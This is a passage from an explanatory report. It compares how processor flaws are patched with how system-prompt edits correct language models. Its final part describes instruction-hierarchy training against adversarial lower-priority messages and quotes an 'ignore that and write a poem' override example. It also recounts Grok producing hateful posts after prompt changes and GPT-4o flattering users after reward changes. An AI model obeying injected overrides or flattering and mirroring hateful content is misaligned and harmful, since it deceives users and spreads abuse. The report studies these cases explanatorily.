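AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) traces the leak, which differs from MDS, to a "false completion". The processor predicts that a load will finish quickly and starts the instructions that depend on it, but the load fails and they receive invalid data left over from something else. The processor later repeats the load and those instructions with the right data. Loads and stores that receive the invalid data don't touch the cache, so the usual cache-timing attack fails, but the data can still change how long other instructions take. AMD found that the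 invalid data can come from the nearest data cache or the queue of stores waiting to finish. An attacker usually has to invoke the victim many times to recover anything, which is easiest when the victim is the kernel.

AMD's repair closely follows Intel's. After the microcode update, privileged code can clear the relevant structures by running VERW. AMD recommends doing this on each switch from trusted to untrusted code and before a core goes idle. It warns that other cache-flushing commands may not work against the cache variant. Linux kernel developers already had a suitable function and replaced its MDS-specific name with a more general one.

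On the affected AMD chips, software must also compare the revision number of the loaded microcode with AMD's list, because the microcode update doesn't set the flag AMD defined to show that VERW has the new effect. Cooper (2025), in *x86/spec-ctrl*, made Xen do this check and then set the flag for its virtual machines, which can't reliably check the revision themselves. AMD says the mitigation may affect performance but gives no figures, and it leaves administrators to decide whether they need it.

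### Gather Data Sampling

Intel needed only microcode to mitigate Gather Data Sampling (GDS), also known as Downfall, which became public in August 2023. A gather instruction collects values from scattered places in memory into one vector register. If a gather runs transiently and faults, the processor can give it old data from the vector registers. Any program that uses vector registers can be a victim, even if it never uses gather instructions. Red Hat's *Gather Data Sampling vulnerability (GDS)* notes that in the worst case an attacker could extract encryption keys.

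The update prevents a gather from passing such data on to later instructions, wherever the gather runs, so the kernel doesn't have to turn the protection on or decide when to apply it. Red Hat says the mitigation works with any kernel version, and Microsoft (2023) told Windows users that they only needed to install the microcode.

An owner can turn the mitigation off by setting the GDS_MITG_DIS bit on every thread of a core. This is the reverse of most earlier mitigations, which software had to turn on, as Sneddon says in *x86/speculation*, the note on the Linux change. Because SGX enclaves depend on the mitigation, a second bit can lock it on. Hypervisors have to deny guests access to GDS_MITG_DIS. Otherwise, as the Linux kernel's *GDS* page explains, a guest could turn the mitigation off, steal data and turn it on again.

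Intel put the cost at up to 50% in extreme cases. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, tested the update on three systems the day after the disclosure, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show* reported these slowdowns:

| Processor | OpenVKL (rendering) | OSPRay (rendering) | AI and scientific programs |
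|---|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 | About 6% | Up to 34% | Up to 17% |
| Xeon Gold 6226R | Not reported | Up to 33% | Up to 20% |
| Core i7-1165G7 | 11% | 19–39% | Not reported |

In a later test of a small server, Phoronix's *The Downfall Mitigation Impact For Xeon E-2300 Series On Linux 6.5* found that the affected programs ran at about 91% of their earlier speed. Red Hat measured a large slowdown only in a test designed as a worst case, and more realistic programs that use gathers slowed by low single-digit percentages. These results don't really conflict, because Larabel was looking for programs that the update slowed and reported the ones he found. A program with no gathers in its busiest code should lose almost no speed, while KPTI slows any program that enters the kernel often.

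Setting the off switch doesn't always restore the old speed. The update also slows CLWB, an instruction that writes cached data back to memory, and Red Hat describes that slowdown as permanent on Skylake chips.

Compiler developers could reduce the slowdown from the microcode update but could not repair the flaw. Intel changed GCC, a widely used compiler, so that it stops generating gathers for the affected chips when it converts ordinary code to vector instructions (Phoronix's *GCC Compiler Adds Software Workaround To Avoid Intel Downfall Performance Hit*). Programs built this way avoid the slow instruction, but they would be no safer on an unpatched chip, because the attacker's program supplies its own gathers.

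Owners without the new microcode can have Linux turn off all of AVX, which is a much blunter option. Turning off AVX2, the set of instructions that introduced gathers, would be enough on these chips, but the Linux kernel's *x86/speculation* explains that the hardware has no switch for AVX2 alone. With AVX off, the processor still reports that it has AVX, so programs that don't check properly will fail.

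### Repairs that only a program's developers can make

Microcode usually doesn't help against the Spectre variant called bounds check bypass. Typical vulnerable code checks that a number from a user is smaller than the length of a table, reads that position in the table, and uses the result, x, as a position in a second table. If the processor predicts that the check will succeed, a number that is far too large makes it read a secret as x. The access to the second table leaves a trace in the cache that reveals x.

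Every instruction here does what the developer asked, and ordinary programs are full of similar code. To find the dangerous cases, someone has to work out which numbers an outsider can control and whether anything the outsider can observe depends on x. Intel warns that the two reads can be far apart, with several function calls between them. It recommends that developers fix exploitable code as they find it, by adding a barrier or clamping the index.

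A more recent flaw was also left to software. In April 2026, AMD (2026) responded to a report about floating-point value injection, in which an attacker makes wrong values appear in vector registers during transient execution. AMD had catalogued this type of flaw in 2021, but the researchers thought theirs was new because it did not need denormals. AMD replied that its description had never required denormals and that its existing guidance remained valid. It announced no microcode update or new switch in the bulletin, which is separate from that month's bulletin on FP-DSS.

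### Eight repairs compared

A dash means that the main repairs did not use that layer.

| Flaw | Microcode | Switch | Operating system | Compiler or application | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division bug | — | — | — | Checks the divisor and rescales both numbers | Under 5% in programs; $475 million for replacements |
| EPYC Rome hang | — | Turns off the CC6 sleep state | Sets the switch, or the owner reboots in time | — | More power when idle |
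| Zenbleed | Fixes the flaw | Bit 9, as a fallback | Chooses between the two | — | Up to 16% in tests of the bit; less with microcode |
| Meltdown | — | — | Gives each program two memory maps | — | 0.1–6% expected at Netflix |
| Bounds check bypass | — | — | Fixes its own vulnerable code | Adds barriers or clamps indexes | Depends on the code; barriers cost more |
| Branch target injection | Adds IBRS, STIBP and IBPB | Bits in IA32_SPEC_CTRL | Uses the new controls | Retpoline | 0–1.5% at Google with retpoline; over 600 ns per system call with early IBRS |
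| MDS and TSA | Gives VERW a new effect | — | Runs VERW before returning to a program | — | Little, according to Intel; AMD gives no figure |
| Gather Data Sampling | Blocks the leak | Turns the mitigation off; turning off AVX is a fallback | Reports the status | Avoids gathers, to save time only | Up to 50% according to Intel; 6–39% in Larabel's rendering tests |

Whether microcode can help depends mainly on whether anything under its control can clear, restrict or turn off the part that leaks. It also matters whether the faulty operation passes through microcode, but that doesn't settle the question. The Pentium's table lookup and Meltdown's permission check are in fixed circuits, and no microcode update repaired either one. The loads in MDS and the branches in branch target injection are ordinary instructions, and the updates left them alone. Microcode could still help because the updates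 changed other instructions, VERW to clear the buffers and wrmsr to control the predictor.

The designers must also have built in a control for that part, and it must be narrow enough to be useful. AMD's engineers could offer bit 9 as a workaround for Zenbleed because the chip's designers had included it years earlier. For Gather Data Sampling, the only available switch also disabled a lot of working functionality.

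Changing a program helps if the program's own code triggers the flaw. With the Pentium bug, the person running the division wanted the right answer and so had reason to avoid the bad divisors. In both Spectre variants, the attacker gets the victim's code to trigger the flaw, and the victim's developers can rewrite that code. In Meltdown, Zenbleed and Gather Data Sampling, the attacker writes the code that triggers the leak. A compiler can't make an attacker avoid an instruction, so the defender has to stop the instruction from leaking data or, as KPTI does, move the secret out of its reach.

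The remaining factor is timing, which depends on which layer has information about where the secrets are. A gather instruction that leaks is dangerous at any moment, so microcode can block it everywhere. Clearing buffers after every instruction would be far too slow, and the kernel can do so only when control passes to code it doesn't trust. Within a single program, even the kernel can't distinguish a harmless array index from one that an outsider chose. Only the program's developers can, which is why bounds check bypass has taken so much manual work.

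The answers can point to more than one layer. Branch target injection, for example, has repairs in four. If every answer is no, the flaw can be repaired only in a new stepping.

### How often makers suggest no workaround

Famous security flaws are a poor sample of what goes wrong in processors. *RemembERR* gives a broader view by collecting the errata that Intel published for 12 generations of Core processors and AMD for its processors since 2008. The same bug often appears in several documents, so the study merged duplicates by comparing titles and checking the matches by hand. This reduced 2,057 Intel entries to 743 distinct errata and 506 AMD entries to 385, for a total of 1,128.

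They then recorded each erratum's triggers (the events that set it off), context (such as running inside a virtual machine) and effects, all at three levels of detail. For example, writing a certain value to a certain MSR counts as an "MSR configuration write" at the middle level and as a configuration change at the top level. The middle level has 60 categories. Two researchers classified the errata independently, using software to filter out categories that clearly didn't apply. They agreed on more than 80% of the classifications before discussing them, and settled their disagreements over seven rounds.

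Intel suggests no workaround for 35.9% of its distinct errata (roughly 267), and AMD suggests none for 28.1% (roughly 108). Together these make up about a third of the total. Some of these bugs may still be repairable, because a maker may not bother with a workaround for a trivial bug, or may know of one that it hasn't published. The shares also don't show which layer supplied the workarounds that do exist.

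All of an erratum's triggers have to occur before the bug appears, so a workaround might need to prevent only one of them. About 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. The most common triggers are MSR configuration writes, changes of power state and power throttling, and firmware or the operating system has some control over all three. Turning off CC6 on the EPYC Rome chips is one such workaround.

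The database says much less about leaks like Spectre, which Intel does not regard as departures from a processor's specification.

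## How processor patches arrive late, misfire or come under attack

A processor repair has no effect until it is running on the owner's computer. The processor's maker writes the microcode update, but other companies usually deliver it, which can take months, and some computers never get it.

### From the processor's maker to the owner

A microcode update can reach a computer in new firmware or with the operating system. For firmware, the processor's maker sends the update to the companies that make computers and motherboards. Each company adds it to the firmware for its own boards, tests it and publishes it, and then the owner has to install it. The operating system route is shorter, because the operating system's vendor includes the update file in its normal software updates and the same file works on every board with that processor.

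Firmware updates are slower partly because there are so many boards. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists new firmware versions for 38 boards or groups of boards to repair a single flaw in AMD's chips. The company was still testing them when it published the list.

AMD released its fix for StackWarp by both routes. This flaw lets whoever runs a cloud server tamper with a customer's protected virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives these release dates:

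| Processors | Microcode by itself | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 | 14 July 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| EPYC 7003 | 14 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 14 July 2025 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC Embedded 9004 | 31 October 2025 | 2 February 2026 |

The firmware dates are when AMD sent the code to computer makers, so owners had to wait longer. For an EPYC 9004 server, the firmware route took at least five months longer than loading the microcode alone. The firmware for the embedded version came out 18 days after researchers published the attack.

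Owners can't always choose the faster route, because some updates work only if the firmware loads them. Board makers also stop publishing firmware for old boards, and many owners never install the updates that are available, as Petkov complained to other Linux developers.

### The processors Intel dropped in 2018

Sometimes the maker doesn't finish the update. In March 2018, Intel was still planning microcode updates against Spectre branch target injection for processors as old as the Core 2. In April, it cancelled them for every Core 2 and about half of the first-generation Core processors (Smith, *Intel Wraps Up Spectre Patching*, 2018). Almost all the processors whose updates Intel cancelled dated from 2007 to 2011 (AIwire, *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown*, 2018).

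Intel gave three possible reasons but did not say which applied to which chips. A chip's design might rule out a practical mitigation, little commercial system software might still support it, or customers might mostly use it in "closed systems" that attackers were less likely to reach.

Only the first of these reasons is a technical limit, and it doesn't seem to explain the whole list. The Core i7-800 and many of the more expensive Core i7-900 chips share Intel's Nehalem design, but Intel released an update for the i7-800 and cancelled the one for the i7-900. Smith found no architectural pattern in the choices and presumed Intel had made them for business reasons.

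Owners of the dropped chips could still get some protection on Linux from retpoline, which needs no new microcode on processors that old.

A maker can also leave a flaw unfixed on a chip it still supports. In a May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) listed "No fix planned" for the vulnerability CVE-2025-48516 on its Ryzen 6000 processors, though it had released firmware for two other vulnerabilities in the same processors as recently as December 2025.

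### Intel withdraws its Spectre microcode

Intel's microcode for Spectre branch target injection, which added the IBRS, STIBP and IBPB controls, reached many computers in January 2018, and some began to restart unexpectedly. On 11 January, Intel acknowledged the problem on its Haswell and Broadwell processors. The following week it said that Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake were also affected, according to a statement quoted in APH Networks' *Intel*.

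Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, had included the microcode in its own updates. It withdrew the microcode on 16 January after customers complained that their computers would no longer start (SecurityWeek's *Red Hat Pulls Spectre Patches Due to Instability*). Red Hat's *RHSA 2018:0093* (2018) replaced it with the last version from before 3 January that the company knew to be good. Red Hat told owners of Haswell, Broadwell and Skylake computers to get new microcode from their hardware vendors immediately.

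Six days later, on 22 January, Navin Shenoy, the head of Intel's data centre business, advised computer makers, cloud providers, software vendors and users to stop deploying the current versions of the update because they could cause "higher than expected reboots and other unpredictable system behavior". *Intel finds root cause of reboot issue introduced by CPU bug patches* (De Maesschalck, 2018) reproduces the announcement. Shenoy wrote that Intel had found the cause of the reboots on Haswell and Broadwell processors, but did not describe it. Intel had already sent partners an early version of a corrected update for testing.

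How an owner could undo a bad microcode update depended on whether the operating system or the firmware loaded it. If the operating system did, the owner only had to replace the file and restart. Firmware would load the bad update again at every start until the owner installed an older firmware version. Dell, HP and Lenovo planned to return customers to earlier firmware, according to CRN's *Microsoft Deploys Windows Update To Help Undo Intel's Troubled Spectre Patch*.

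Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* describes a Windows update that turned off the mitigation without changing the firmware or removing the microcode that the mitigation used. In Microsoft's tests, this stopped the unexpected behaviour on computers with the faulty microcode. This suggests that using the microcode's new controls caused the problem and that loading the microcode was harmless by itself, though Microsoft did not draw this conclusion.

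Turning off the mitigation left Windows exposed to branch target injection again. But as of 25 January, Microsoft knew of no attacks on its customers that had used the flaw, while the instability from the patch could cause data loss or corruption. For most owners of the affected computers, the patch was probably more dangerous than the flaw that month.

Intel began releasing corrected microcode in February, as Microsoft later noted, and finished in April, when it also gave up on patching the older chips. The faulty patches had taken months to develop, according to Fortune (2018). The corrected microcode had to go through the same companies as the faulty version, and MCPmag (2018) expected that how soon owners got it would depend on how quickly computer makers tested it.

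### Microcode that let processors damage themselves

Intel's Spectre microcode caused problems only while it was in use, but the original microcode on some 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors contributed to lasting physical damage.

Owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors reported repeated crashes and freezes. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* gives Intel's explanation that high voltage and temperature age the circuit in each core that distributes the clock signal, the regular pulse that keeps the core's parts in step. This aging distorts the pulse and makes the system unstable. Intel calls the problem "Vmin shift" because it raises the minimum voltage at which the processor works reliably.

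A processor asks the motherboard for the voltage it needs. By examining chips that customers had returned, Intel found that a microcode algorithm was asking for too much. Motherboard settings and the processor's behaviour at high temperatures added to the problem. Intel made five changes over roughly a year:

| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommended default settings | Motherboards that exceeded Intel's power guidance |
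| June 2024 | Microcode 0x125 | Core i9 chips that kept running fast even when hot |
| August 2024 | Microcode 0x129 | Frequent requests for high voltage; limits requests above 1.55 volts |
| September 2024 | Microcode 0x12B | High voltage while the processor was idle or lightly used |
| 2025 | Microcode 0x12F | Systems that ran for days with little work to do |

Each microcode release dealt with a condition that earlier ones had missed or only partly covered. Intel called 0x129 a partial mitigation. It released 0x12F after a limited number of reports about lightly used systems, but said the reports did not change its explanation of the cause.

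None of the updates could reverse the ageing. In an invented example, a new core needs 1.20 volts at a certain speed and receives 1.25. After months of excessive voltage, the core needs 1.30 volts, so programs crash at 1.25. An update that limits the highest voltages slows further ageing, but the core still needs 1.30 volts.

Intel was fairly open about this limit, describing 0x129 as a preventive measure for processors that did not yet have symptoms. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* addresses whether the update will fix a processor that already has problems, and refers owners with consistent symptoms to customer support or the seller. Intel also extended its warranty, because a badly degraded chip may need replacing.

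Delay mattered more here than with most bugs because a desktop processor could age a little more each week it ran without the update, whereas a late security patch protects a computer as well as an early one if nobody attacked it in the meantime. Intel had no ready way for owners to check whether their processors had aged. The voltage updates also had to come through firmware. Intel ruled out distributing 0x129 through operating systems, and Hannaford warned that getting 0x12B to owners might take several weeks.

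The updates have little effect on speed. In Intel's tests of a Core i9-14900K, the performance difference between microcode versions 0x125 and 0x12B was within normal run-to-run variation.

Microcode can therefore be faulty as shipped with the chip or in a later repair. Owners could undo the January 2018 mistake by going back to older microcode, but that would not have helped a degraded desktop processor, because the damage was in the circuits.

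### EntrySign

Intel's mistakes were in its own microcode, whereas the EntrySign flaw let people outside AMD load their own microcode onto AMD's processors. Google researchers reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024 and made it public in February 2025.

The signature check on an update compares hashes, so it is secure only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. AMD calculated the hashes with CMAC, a function designed to let people who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. It isn't designed to be secure against someone who knows the key.

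Every AMD processor with this check had to contain the key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could use it against all the others that shared it. The key was also already public, as Google's team recognised it as an example printed in a standard from NIST, the US standards institute. AMD had used it from the first Zen processors until at least Zen 4. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's account of the cause.

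With the key, the researchers could make processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. Their demonstration made rdrand, the random-number instruction, return 4 every time, but marked each result as invalid so that properly written software would reject it. Real attackers would not take that precaution. Wang and colleagues' password theft, on an Intel chip whose checks they had bypassed, shows how much harm unauthorised microcode can do.

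To use EntrySign, an attacker must already have administrator access to the computer and work from outside any virtual machine. On an ordinary PC, someone with that much control can already read the files and install software. The danger is greater in a cloud data centre, where some customers rent confidential virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP technology is supposed to protect these machines even from the company that runs the server, but the server's administrator can use EntrySign to get around that protection.

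The severity scores reflect this difference. AMD rated the threat to confidential virtual machines 7.2 (High). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025), the separate entry for the flaw's general effects, lists a score of 6.4 (Medium).

### An early leak and a long repair

AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December 2024. Google delayed publication until 3 February 2025, 131 days after reporting the flaw, and withheld the details for another month because so many companies had to act in sequence.

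Despite the secrecy, news of the fix came out early, in January 2025, when the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned it on a page offering new firmware (Ormandy, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*). The new microcode was not yet in the collection of files that Linux systems use, so the ASUS firmware contained the only public copy, and people were already discussing how to extract it. Ormandy, one of the researchers who had found the flaw, had not seen AMD's fix until then. ASUS removed the mention within a day or so. An attacker can find a flaw by comparing a patch with the code it replaces, so an early release by one company can put the customers of slower ones at risk.

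AMD's fix replaces the weak function with a secure one. But the old check is part of the chip's built-in microcode, so it applies at every start until the new microcode loads. If the operating system does the loading, an attacker who controls the operating system can load other microcode first. New firmware closes this gap by updating the AMD Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the chip, which ensures the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load any microcode.

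AMD's later updates have a new kind of signature that processors with old firmware can't verify. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), trying to load such an update on one of these processors can cause a fault. With an older version of Linux, the computer may also fall back to the microcode in its outdated firmware and lose security fixes it previously had.

To prevent this, AMD lets computers with old firmware load a final compatible version from its 27 October 2025 release. Newer Linux kernels detect the old firmware and choose that version automatically. But if the board's maker never publishes new firmware, the computer can't load any later microcode repairs, including those for flaws unrelated to EntrySign.

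The Linux fixes have also taken a long time. Ubuntu lists 13 kernel changes, starting with one that made Linux load only updates whose hashes match those it expects. Several others correct earlier changes, for example by adding processor models that developers had forgotten. In April 2026, 14 months after the disclosure, Ubuntu had the new kernel and microcode ready only for version 26.04. For earlier versions, it was still working on the kernel and would not supply microcode newer than AMD's July 2025 release until the kernel was ready.

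### StackWarp

StackWarp, made public in January 2026, exploits a disable bit. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (*StackWarp*, 2026) found it by adapting Kogler and colleagues' method of changing MSR bits one at a time and looking for effects. They changed bits on one thread of a core while a confidential virtual machine ran test programs on the other thread.

One undocumented bit turned off the stack engine. The stack pointer, a register that holds the address of the top of a program's stack, changes whenever the program adds or removes an item. The stack engine keeps a running count of these changes early in the processor's work, so later instructions don't have to wait for each one.

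The two threads on a core share the switch, but the processor doesn't properly coordinate changes to it between them. For example, when the virtual machine puts two 8-byte values on its stack, the stack pointer should move by 16 bytes. If the host changes the switch at the wrong moment, the processor writes both values to memory but leaves the pointer where it was. When the host changes the switch back, the processor moves the pointer by the missing 16 bytes, but the program may be doing something else by then.

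The program then looks for its data in the wrong place. It can use the wrong value or return to the wrong part of the code, even though the host never reads or writes its encrypted memory. Zhang and colleagues could control the size of the shift, up to 640 bytes at a time. They recovered a private encryption key from a single faulty signature, logged in through OpenSSH without the right password, and gained full control of a virtual machine in two other ways.

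AMD scored the flaw 3.2 (Low) on version 3.1 of the standard severity scale and 4.6 (Medium) on version 4.0. For both scores, AMD assumed a limited effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that recovered a private key. The low scores are easier to defend because an attacker first needs control of the host, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against attackers who have that control.

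AMD and the researchers also disagree about which chips are affected. Zhang and colleagues count the EPYC 7252, a Zen 2 chip, as vulnerable, while AMD lists its whole EPYC 7002 series as not affected. The researchers counted chips that support any version of AMD's encrypted virtual machines, but AMD's bulletin is about SEV-SNP, the newest version, which may explain the disagreement.

The researchers told AMD about StackWarp on 24 March 2025, and AMD released microcode for its main server chips that July. Theobald (2026) notes in *StackWarp* that customers can load it on a running server. AMD attributes the flaw to missing access controls on the bit. The researchers had suggested using microcode to stop the host from changing the bit, or adding a lock that firmware sets at startup, and expected neither to slow the processor. A customer can check the microcode version in the attestation report,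 a signed statement of the server's security state that a confidential virtual machine can request.

### Protecting the means of repair

EntrySign used forged microcode updates and StackWarp misused the stack engine's switch, so both attacks exploited mechanisms that also help manufacturers repair their chips. Manufacturers have to protect these mechanisms in addition to the rest of the processor. For updates, that includes the signature check and the firmware that loads the update. For disable bits, manufacturers have to consider how each one affects the other thread on the core. Outsiders can do little of this checking themselves when thousands of registers are undocumented, as on the Threadripper that Kogler and colleagues examined.

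Unlike Meltdown and Zenbleed, which needed no special privileges, EntrySign and StackWarp cannot be carried out by an ordinary program. EntrySign requires administrator privileges, and StackWarp requires control of the hypervisor. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) states that, as of June 2025, AMD had received no reports of attacks using EntrySign. Such attacks could have gone unnoticed, however, because malicious microcode may leave nothing for the operating system to log.

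AMD also released updates in response to both attacks. Without them, a cloud provider could have stopped StackWarp by running only one thread on each core until it replaced the chips, which would have reduced its capacity somewhat. There is therefore still a case for being able to patch a processor despite these attacks, but it is weaker for computers whose makers no longer supply the firmware.

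## How system prompts correct a model's behaviour without retraining

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can change the system prompt for every user at once. Nobody has to install anything, so the change avoids the chain of vendors that slows processor updates. However, the model may not follow the new text, or the text may alter answers the operator never meant to change.

### From new text to new output

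Adding "Avoid flattery" to a system prompt puts a few more tokens ahead of the user's question. In each layer of the model, a step called attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes in information from those tokens according to their scores. The new line can therefore affect the activations of every later token, including each token of the reply.

Editing a system prompt changes the probabilities of a model's possible replies without changing its weights. Hypothetically, an edit might reduce the share of replies that open with a compliment from 40% to 3%. A prompt edit is less reliable than a match register, which diverts a processor every time execution reaches the chosen address.

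### What a longer prompt costs

Every request includes the system prompt, so each extra line adds some computation. Providers reduce this by caching, which means storing the results for the start of a prompt and reusing them when a later request begins with the same text. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to AI models, reading a cached token for Anthropic's Claude models costs a tenth of the normal price, and storing one for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price.

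Take a 5,000-token prompt and 1,000 requests that arrive close enough together to keep the cache alive. Without caching, the operator pays for 5 million prompt tokens. With caching, the cost is equivalent to:

5,000 × 1.25 + 999 × 5,000 × 0.1 ≈ 506,000 tokens

That is about a tenth as much, so price alone is seldom a reason to leave a line out. However, a long prompt can make the answers worse. The programmer Simon Willison reported in 2026 that the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had recently shrunk by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' work.

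### Training a model to put the operator first

The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the same layers process all of it with the same weights. A language model has no equivalent of the processor circuits that check whether a program may read the kernel's memory, though Meltdown showed that this check can come too late. Whether the model follows the operator or the user when they disagree depends on its training.

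OpenAI trains its models on an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool. System instructions come from the model's provider, developer instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, and tool messages from sources such as web searches. The researchers define correct behaviour with sets. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, starting with the system:

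- If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ is the overlap.
- If they don't, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, so the model should ignore the lower-priority instruction.

A model can sometimes satisfy two prompts at once. In an experiment by Willison, GPT-5 appeared to receive a hidden prompt containing the date, even when a developer used it directly. When Willison added an instruction to speak French and asked for the date, GPT-5 gave it in French, which satisfied both prompts. But if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should refuse.

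These rules describe what the training aims for, and no program applies them when the model runs. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. They prepared simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction and a short program to check whether a reply obeyed it.
2. A second model wrote lower-priority messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini disobey, tested them on it and revised them.
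3. GPT-5-Mini answered the resulting prompts several times. The program scored the replies, and the training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt described as not confidential. Without these tasks, the model could have scored well by refusing whenever it saw the word "password".

| Test | Before training | After training |
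|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Attacks by human testers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

Training helped a great deal, though it slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat. The human testers still succeeded about 12% of the time.

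Other researchers have tried to teach finer distinctions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the part of a request that conflicts with the system prompt and to answer the rest. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains them to treat high-priority instructions as a function and low-priority ones as the data it works on. For example, if the operator tells the model to translate and the user writes "ignore that and write a poem", the model should translate that sentence.

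This training changes the weights, so it has to happen before release. An operator can correct a released model through its prompt only because earlier training made the model responsive to prompts.

### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt it used there. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

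Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck pointed out that the replies made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's output normally varies (Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025)).

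xAI restored the previous prompt, and the replies had apparently stopped by the next day. Because the fault began with the edit and ended with its removal, the prompt was almost certainly the cause.

The edit may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives". xAI did not confirm a connection. The reported wording came from Grok itself, and a chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence.

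### Grok and "MechaHitler", July 2025

Late on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around Grok added instructions that xAI had stopped using. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X. In that time, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked about a remark it had made on someone's surname, it replied with antisemitic stereotypes, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

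xAI searched for the cause by removing instructions and testing the result. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines it blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused to go along with them. xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganised the code that had added them.

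NPR had linked the posts to a different line, in xAI's published prompt. This line encouraged "politically incorrect" claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. xAI removed it on 8 July, but a version that asks for "empirical evidence" was in the revised prompt a few days later, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. xAI probably wouldn't have brought the line back if its tests had shown it to be the main cause.

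Some observers doubted that a prompt alone could do this. Before xAI gave its explanation, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change can't push other models into racism.

However, Mowshowitz also noted that only the public bot had reportedly misbehaved, not the private version of Grok. That is consistent with a fault in instructions added only to the public bot. Most likely, the prompt triggered the posts and Grok's weights made it unusually easy to trigger. xAI blamed only the prompt, which it could fix without retraining. Deleting the lines stopped the posts but would not have made the model more resistant to another bad prompt.

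### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

With GPT-4o, the fault was in the weights. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this sycophancy to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

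By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

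Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the old system prompt and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later said that the old prompt's "vibe" line had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The mistake was easy to make because a better prompt can reduce a symptom even if the old prompt didn't cause it.

OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of how much the flattery decreased. It also restored the older weights, so it evidently did not consider the prompt change a sufficient fix. The change limited the damage for the day or two that the restoration took.

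### Grok 4's web searches and Codex's goblins

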